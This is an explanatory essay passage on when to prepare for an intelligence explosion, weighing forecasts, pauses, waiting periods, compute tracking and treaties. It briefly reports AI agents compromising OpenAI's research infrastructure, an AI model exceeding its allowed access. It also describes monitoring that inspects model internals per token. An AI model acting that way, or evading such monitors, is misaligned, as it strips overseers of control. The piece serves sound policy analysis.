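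The same survey shows how quickly such forecasts can go out of date. Experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

### Problems that later AI can't solve

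Perhaps we can leave most preparation to future AI. If the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, has goals that conflict with ours, it will take over and our other preparations won't matter. If it shares our goals, it can solve our other problems. In that case, the only thing to work on now would be alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster than people can, expanding a manual search today will help only for the few years until then. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology and on technology for changing people's preferences until later. But some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a group might use moderately advanced AI to seize a country, and would then control any superintelligence that came later.

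In other cases, the chance to prevent a problem comes well before the problem itself. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last important one has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Warnings about problems like these have to come before the agreements are made, which may be long before the intelligence explosion.

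Superintelligence may not shorten some delays much. An AI could draft a good treaty in a minute, but governments would still have to agree to it, and negotiations can take years. Officials and company heads usually serve for years, and people need time to learn enough to judge the advice that AI gives them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's last reason is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of ending up with all the power that superintelligence brings. It would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share, so it has a reason to agree with its rivals in advance that the winner will share. It would no longer have that reason after winning. But the winner might break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that a binding agreement is possible "in principle".

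### Early work and late work

Early work can also go to waste. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. It may turn out that a different part of AI was more dangerous, that laws were what mattered, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord calls this nearsightedness, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. He thought research on a specific risk in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

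Other work is more valuable early. A group heading in the wrong direction should find out as soon as possible. Training is useful for longer if people do it at the start, and an hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of other people's work later. Research may also need many steps that have to be done in order, so adding people at the end wouldn't speed it up much. Ord was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years. He advised spending the next decade mostly on finding the right direction, training and recruiting, and leaving most research on specific risks until later.

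This advice depended on having plenty of time. In a survey that Ord cited, the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, then 26 years away. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world is now 2038, about 12 years away, so the best time for specific research is now much closer. Resources also have less time to grow. At 3% a year, invested money doubles in about 23 years but grows by only a third in ten.

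Ord is very unsure when AI will transform the world, and gives an 80% chance that it will happen between 3 and 100 years from now. He thinks governments should do more in case it happens soon, when the world would be least prepared. But he thinks the people who already work on AI risk may have focused too much on that possibility. New research fields take many years to build but could matter a great deal if the change comes late. Ord had never heard of AI governance when Allan Dafoe told him about it ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of people.

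### Aaronson's doubts

*The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, is a good statement of the case for working on something else. Aaronson accepted that superintelligent AI was possible, but thought researchers should begin with easier questions they would have to answer first anyway. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but even the best of them couldn't have predicted how long it would take. He also thought the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one. If forced to guess, he would have said human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away.

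Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it would take a long time. He wrote that powered flight and atomic energy looked fifty years away or impossible when they were only five years away.

Aaronson used to think it ridiculous that human-level AI might simply emerge once computers were fast enough. He later wrote that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution", in a comment reprinted in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022). In *On being wrong about AI*, he says the evidence changed his mind during the pandemic, and he then took a two-year position at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety. Even with hindsight, he doesn't know of any principle that would have let him predict what happened.

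His mistake about the date is a reason not to wait for experts to agree, since he is an expert in a closely related field and took more than a decade to change his mind. The mistake doesn't weaken his point about wrong goals. Large language models didn't exist in 2008, so anyone working then on the safety of a particular kind of AI could easily have chosen the wrong kind. That is a reason to favour preparations that would be useful whatever the technology is, such as training people or keeping money in reserve.

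Aaronson also thought war, poverty, disease and climate change were better uses of most people's attention. He didn't object to a few people devoting their lives to the singularity, just as some should worry about asteroids, but thought their work meant everyone else had less need to worry about it. His argument is about how many people should prepare, which depends on how much good they could do elsewhere. If a dollar spent on disease does ten dollars' worth of good, then in the example with a 1% chance and a 5% cut, preparing is the better choice only if the loss is more than 20,000 times the cost of preparation.

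### Huge stakes and long chains

An expected-value calculation can justify almost anything if the stakes can grow without limit. Someone could claim that a project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a trillion trillion future people, which would rank it above any ordinary charity. Such a claim is also almost impossible to check, because the chance is far too small to estimate.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of the risk to humanity's survival tend to weaken the case for reducing that risk. A simplified calculation shows why. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity lasts five centuries on average. If the risk is 1%, it lasts a hundred centuries on average. In both cases, removing the risk for one century adds one century to the average, because the same danger returns in the next. Prevention is worth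 far more if the danger is high now and will later fall, but the claim that it will fall needs separate support.

The case for preparing early doesn't have to depend on the distant future, though. A 1% chance isn't tiny by the standards of insurance, and a loss of 2,000 times the cost of preparing can fall entirely on people who are alive today. One test of a proposed measure is whether it would still be worthwhile if only those people counted. If it wouldn't, its supporters are relying on the kind of number that makes the objection reasonable.

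Preparing can be justified even if the argument has several uncertain steps. Giving premises 2 to 5 a 70% chance each made the total about 24%. At 30% each, the total is only 0.8%, but a measure that cuts the loss by 5% is still worth its cost if the loss is more than about 2,500 times that cost. If the loss is only slightly above that threshold, though, waiting is better even when there is little chance of enough warning. Some preparations would also help if only some of the premises held, for example if AI made research ten times faster and then stopped improving.

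### Preparation that hastens the event

Some preparation could make the danger arrive sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting data and building software that would let AI work on important problems a few months earlier, which they think could be enormously useful during an intelligence explosion. But a tool that helps AI do safety research may also help it do research on making AI more powerful.

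A small increase in the chance of the event can cancel a measure's benefit. For example, a measure that cuts the loss by 5% does more harm than good if it also raises the chance of the event from 1% to more than about 1.053%. Bringing the event forward can also do harm, even if it doesn't make the event more likely, because it leaves less time for measures that take years. Training officials to understand AI is unlikely to have either effect, while building better AI research agents could easily have both.

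## What can be done beforehand

Training officials to understand AI would be useful even without an intelligence explosion, because governments already have to make decisions about AI, whereas a treaty on sharing the gains from superintelligence would be useful only if there were such gains. Other measures, such as delaying a training run, mainly give the rest more time to take effect.

The table sorts some measures in this way. It gives a rough lead time for each and what people would lose by taking it if no intelligence explosion came.

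| Measure | When it pays off | Lead time | Cost if no explosion comes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing security flaws | Either way | Weeks to find them, longer to fix them | Almost none | Anthropic's search for flaws in important software |
| Publishing data on how far AI does AI research | Either way | Months | Staff time and some secrecy | OpenAI's reports of September and November 2026 |
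| Promising to stop at a set danger level | Only if AI reaches that level | Months for a company, years for a treaty | Very little | OpenAI's rule on "Critical" risks |
| Delaying one training run | Buys time | None | A later product | Anthropic's six-week delay |
| Waiting before using each new model for research | Buys time | Days for a company, longer for a law | Slower research | Anthropic's 14-day experiment |
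| A pause that rivals can verify | Buys time | Years | Postponed benefits for everyone | None yet; arms control treaties come closest |

How useful these measures are depends on how much time is left. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while Ord's median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038. A treaty that takes five years would be far too late for the 2027 date but comfortably early for 2038.

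Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, takes the short forecast seriously and objects that most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans that won't produce results within 6 to 12 months. He wants them to press AI companies or the government of California to slow development. But if everyone took this advice and the change came in 2038, nobody would have spent the intervening years on the slower measures.

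### Measures that help either way

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer measures that don't depend on a forecast of superintelligence. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations adopt technology slowly even when it improves quickly. They want to make society better able to limit damage and recover from it. Their suggestions include protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents, and helping the people who defend computer systems to use AI.

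Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an example of the last suggestion. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in the project's first weeks. Fixing the flaws now takes longer than finding them, so the lead time depends on how fast programmers can write and install the repairs.

Some of the proposals in MacAskill and Moorhouse's Forethought paper would also help either way. Civil servants in the United States and Britain who work on sensitive subjects can't easily use the best public AI models. MacAskill and Moorhouse would change the rules, negotiate confidentiality agreements with developers and start training staff now. They also want AI tools that check arguments, make forecasts and brief politicians. A government could change its purchasing rules within months, but officials would need longer to learn when to trust the AI's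 advice.

Publicly tracking progress toward recursive self-improvement takes little money or time. In September 2026 OpenAI said the law should require it and other companies to publish such tracking, and released its own figures without waiting for a law. A second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed in November. But under a voluntary system, each company chooses what to measure and what to keep secret.

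Tracking is more useful if people decide beforehand what they will do when a measure reaches a certain level. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if every advance is modest, there may never be a moment when most people agree that something serious is happening. They suggest agreeing on a trigger point, such as AI doing 50% of the labour of machine learning researchers.

That threshold depends on how the work is measured. OpenAI's agents were already doing about three quarters of the work in August, measured by running time, though people still set the research priorities. A workable trigger would have to name the measure as well as the percentage, and a company that doesn't want to stop has a reason to argue for whichever measure is rising most slowly.

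### Resilience or planning for superintelligence

The two programmes have a lot in common. All four writers want companies to disclose more and governments to understand AI better, and all worry about a few people controlling AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse would spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keep the best AI available to many parties. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to confine powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because they think such policies would be hard to enforce and would leave society depending on a handful of companies, any of which might fail.

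The programmes conflict over measures that make sense only if superintelligence is near. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic steps to control it would do a lot of harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, for example by worsening inequality. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to slow the intelligence explosion, partly by having the leading country and its allies build a lead large enough to let them be careful. Such a lead could concentrate power, which their other suggestions are meant to prevent, unless the leader credibly promises to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible is very hard.

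The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, says its dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor stems from different views about recursive self-improvement. Its *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* predicts that AI will enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years and become so capable that estimates of what it can't do will no longer matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow change includes the regulation of medical devices and the European Union's AI law. They argue that such rules already strongly limit how fast AI can be adopted in the most consequential work. The AI Futures Project replied that the world's most influential website had just "pushed an untested update", but one company's carelessness doesn't refute a claim about hospitals. Medical regulation is also weak evidence about the speed of AI research, because a laboratory can use its own new model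 without asking a medical regulator. The study in which AI agents failed to write publishable papers is more relevant to whether recursive self-improvement will be slow, though it covered only two papers.

Resilience also works best against damage that people can repair. A hospital can restore its computers after a cyberattack, but a country might never get rid of a group that had used AI to seize power. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that restrictions on AI are hard to reverse too. Both sides could still agree now on restrictions that take effect only if AI becomes dangerous enough.

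### Promises with a trigger

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement to limit claims on resources beyond Earth. The limits could apply only after an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. If neither happened, the parties would have given up only the time spent negotiating, though the negotiations would be no shorter than for an agreement that applied immediately.

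A company can make this kind of promise much faster. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, committed the company to pause development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and tightened restrictions on it.

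Developers can also decide beforehand what an AI should do in a crisis. Suppose its instructions are to obey both the American constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to work out how sure the AI must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. A developer could do this before training its next model. An AI that refuses to help anyone seize power would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

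Another of their proposals is for human researchers, whom AI companies still need, to form a union and refuse to work for any company or government that crosses certain lines. The researchers would lose most of this influence once AI could do their jobs. The closest thing so far is an open letter from July 2026, in which employees of leading AI companies called for the ability to slow AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among those who signed, and a letter that management signs puts much less pressure on a company than a threat to leave.

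### What OpenAI's restrictions did

OpenAI began slowing some of its work in July. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the newest models it planned to release. According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety.

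According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to isolate risky experiments from the internet and extend its monitoring. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they should stop the work. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

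OpenAI published this account on 18 August, about four weeks after the shutdown. Many Astra experiments were still waiting for safer environments, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Even a well-funded company working on its own computers needed more than a month to put these safeguards fully in place.

OpenAI also reported how its use of computing power changed after it restricted Astra to more secure environments on 7 August. Over the next week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2%.

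The restrictions did a lot to keep a possibly dangerous model out of insecure environments. They did much less to reduce experimentation overall, even though the company wanted them to work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. An hour of computing on a weaker model may teach researchers less, so research could have slowed by more than 2%. But a rule meant to slow AI research as a whole would have to cover every model, because a company can move its chips to unrestricted work within days.

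### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. A commenter there wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway, which is impossible to tell from the announcement alone.

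Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of the self-improvement loop, which measures progress in effective compute, a combination of computing power and better algorithms.

The model also requires an estimate of how much effective compute an AI must have before it can take over coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they originally based this estimate on the length of the software tasks AI could complete. They now prefer to estimate how many times faster AI makes engineers, subtract one (so three times as fast becomes two), and extend the trend in how quickly the result doubles.

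A six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic continues its research with the models it already has. Suppose AI makes research 1.7 times as fast with the new model and 1.6 times as fast with the old one. Using the old model for 42 extra days then loses 42 × 0.1 = 4.2 days' worth of research without AI, which the company can do in about two and a half days with the new model. The 1.6 is invented, but it shows how a six-week delay can set research back by only a few days when each model is only slightly better than the last.

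Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate could be further off if dangerous capabilities depend more on the size of the training run than on the speed of research. But if it is about right, the delay also set Anthropic back less than Amodei suggested. Anthropic may lose sales by releasing its next model later, but it loses only a few days of progress toward more powerful AI, and its security staff get six more weeks to work.

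### Waiting before using a new model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators inside AI companies, the pace of development, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day version.

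annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a similar law could work. The developer would give an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of a model. It could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over, unless the auditor allowed an exception in an emergency. The wait could begin at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models.

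Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence. The table shows their results and Lifland's.

| Wait after each new model | Delay until AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
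| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Every new model brings another wait, so the total delay to superintelligence is longer than a single wait. It isn't much longer, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind, while they wait. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the same model, so they could share errors.

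Amodei argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't gain that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and he likens Amodei's proposal to slowing to 85. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but he sees some value in practising with a short one.

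### Competition and cheating

A company that slows down alone may let a rival overtake it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that when OpenAI made its pause public in August, Anthropic saw no need to pause too. Anthropic had written in June that a pause by one laboratory mainly changes which laboratory leads, and that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that even OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown.

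Anthropic proposes making a joint pause possible, and expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. An agreement would have to include well-funded laboratories in several countries and settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and they use equipment with many other uses. Countries have verified arms agreements before, including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, but by Anthropic's account, building the necessary systems and trust took decades.

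The AI Futures Project would start sooner. In a post, it argues that the American government could already make companies slow down with "little setup time". Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but go no faster than they had to. The project's longer plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

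Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most before losing its lead. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, so he considers an agreement with China necessary.

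Such an agreement needs a way to catch cheating. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies record what all their chips are doing and publish the totals. In its example, research on making AI more capable falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. Because the limit applies to all such research, a company couldn't get around it by moving chips from one model to another, as happened at OpenAI.

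A company could disguise forbidden research as something else. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version of their system wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but they think extra audits could keep the error to about 6%. Finding a secret data centre is a separate problem, because audits cover only the computers a company has declared.

### What the American government has done

The White House has taken smaller steps than a pause. According to Amodei, Anthropic has given outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence encourages AI companies to do something similar. The White House has also moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

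Both measures could help even if the shortest forecasts are right, because they can start without a treaty, and both would cost little if no intelligence explosion came. But evaluators may need months to understand a company's systems, and a hotline is useful only if the country where an incident happens chooses to report it. Neither measure would slow the research.

### What a delay would cost

Slowing AI also delays any benefits it would bring, including for safety. OpenAI argues that automated researchers could help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. A waiting period can avoid much of this delay if, like Anthropic's version, it restricts only research aimed at making models more capable.

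wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a temporary pause would become permanent. In the short run, AI progress depends on rising investment. If investors lost confidence, the post argues, a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period with little funding or progress, and the chance might not come again. It considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone alive will eventually die anyway.

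This is a stronger objection to stopping AI altogether than to slowing research. In Dean and Larsen's example, companies would still have income because they would use half of their computing power to serve customers. But they might find it harder to raise money for larger data centres, and nobody knows how investors would react to a long slowdown because none has been tried.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is close to the most optimistic assumption possible. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A three-day delay would have to lower it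 by only about 0.006 points, but three days may not be long enough to achieve even that reduction.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider starting the explosion earlier to make it less abrupt. If people improved algorithms faster now, there would be less left to improve when AI takes over the research, so the software loop would reach its limit sooner and the fastest period would be less extreme. The benefits would also arrive earlier. But this would leave less time for treaties and training, and it would help only if the algorithms are close enough to their limits for a few years of human work to make a difference.
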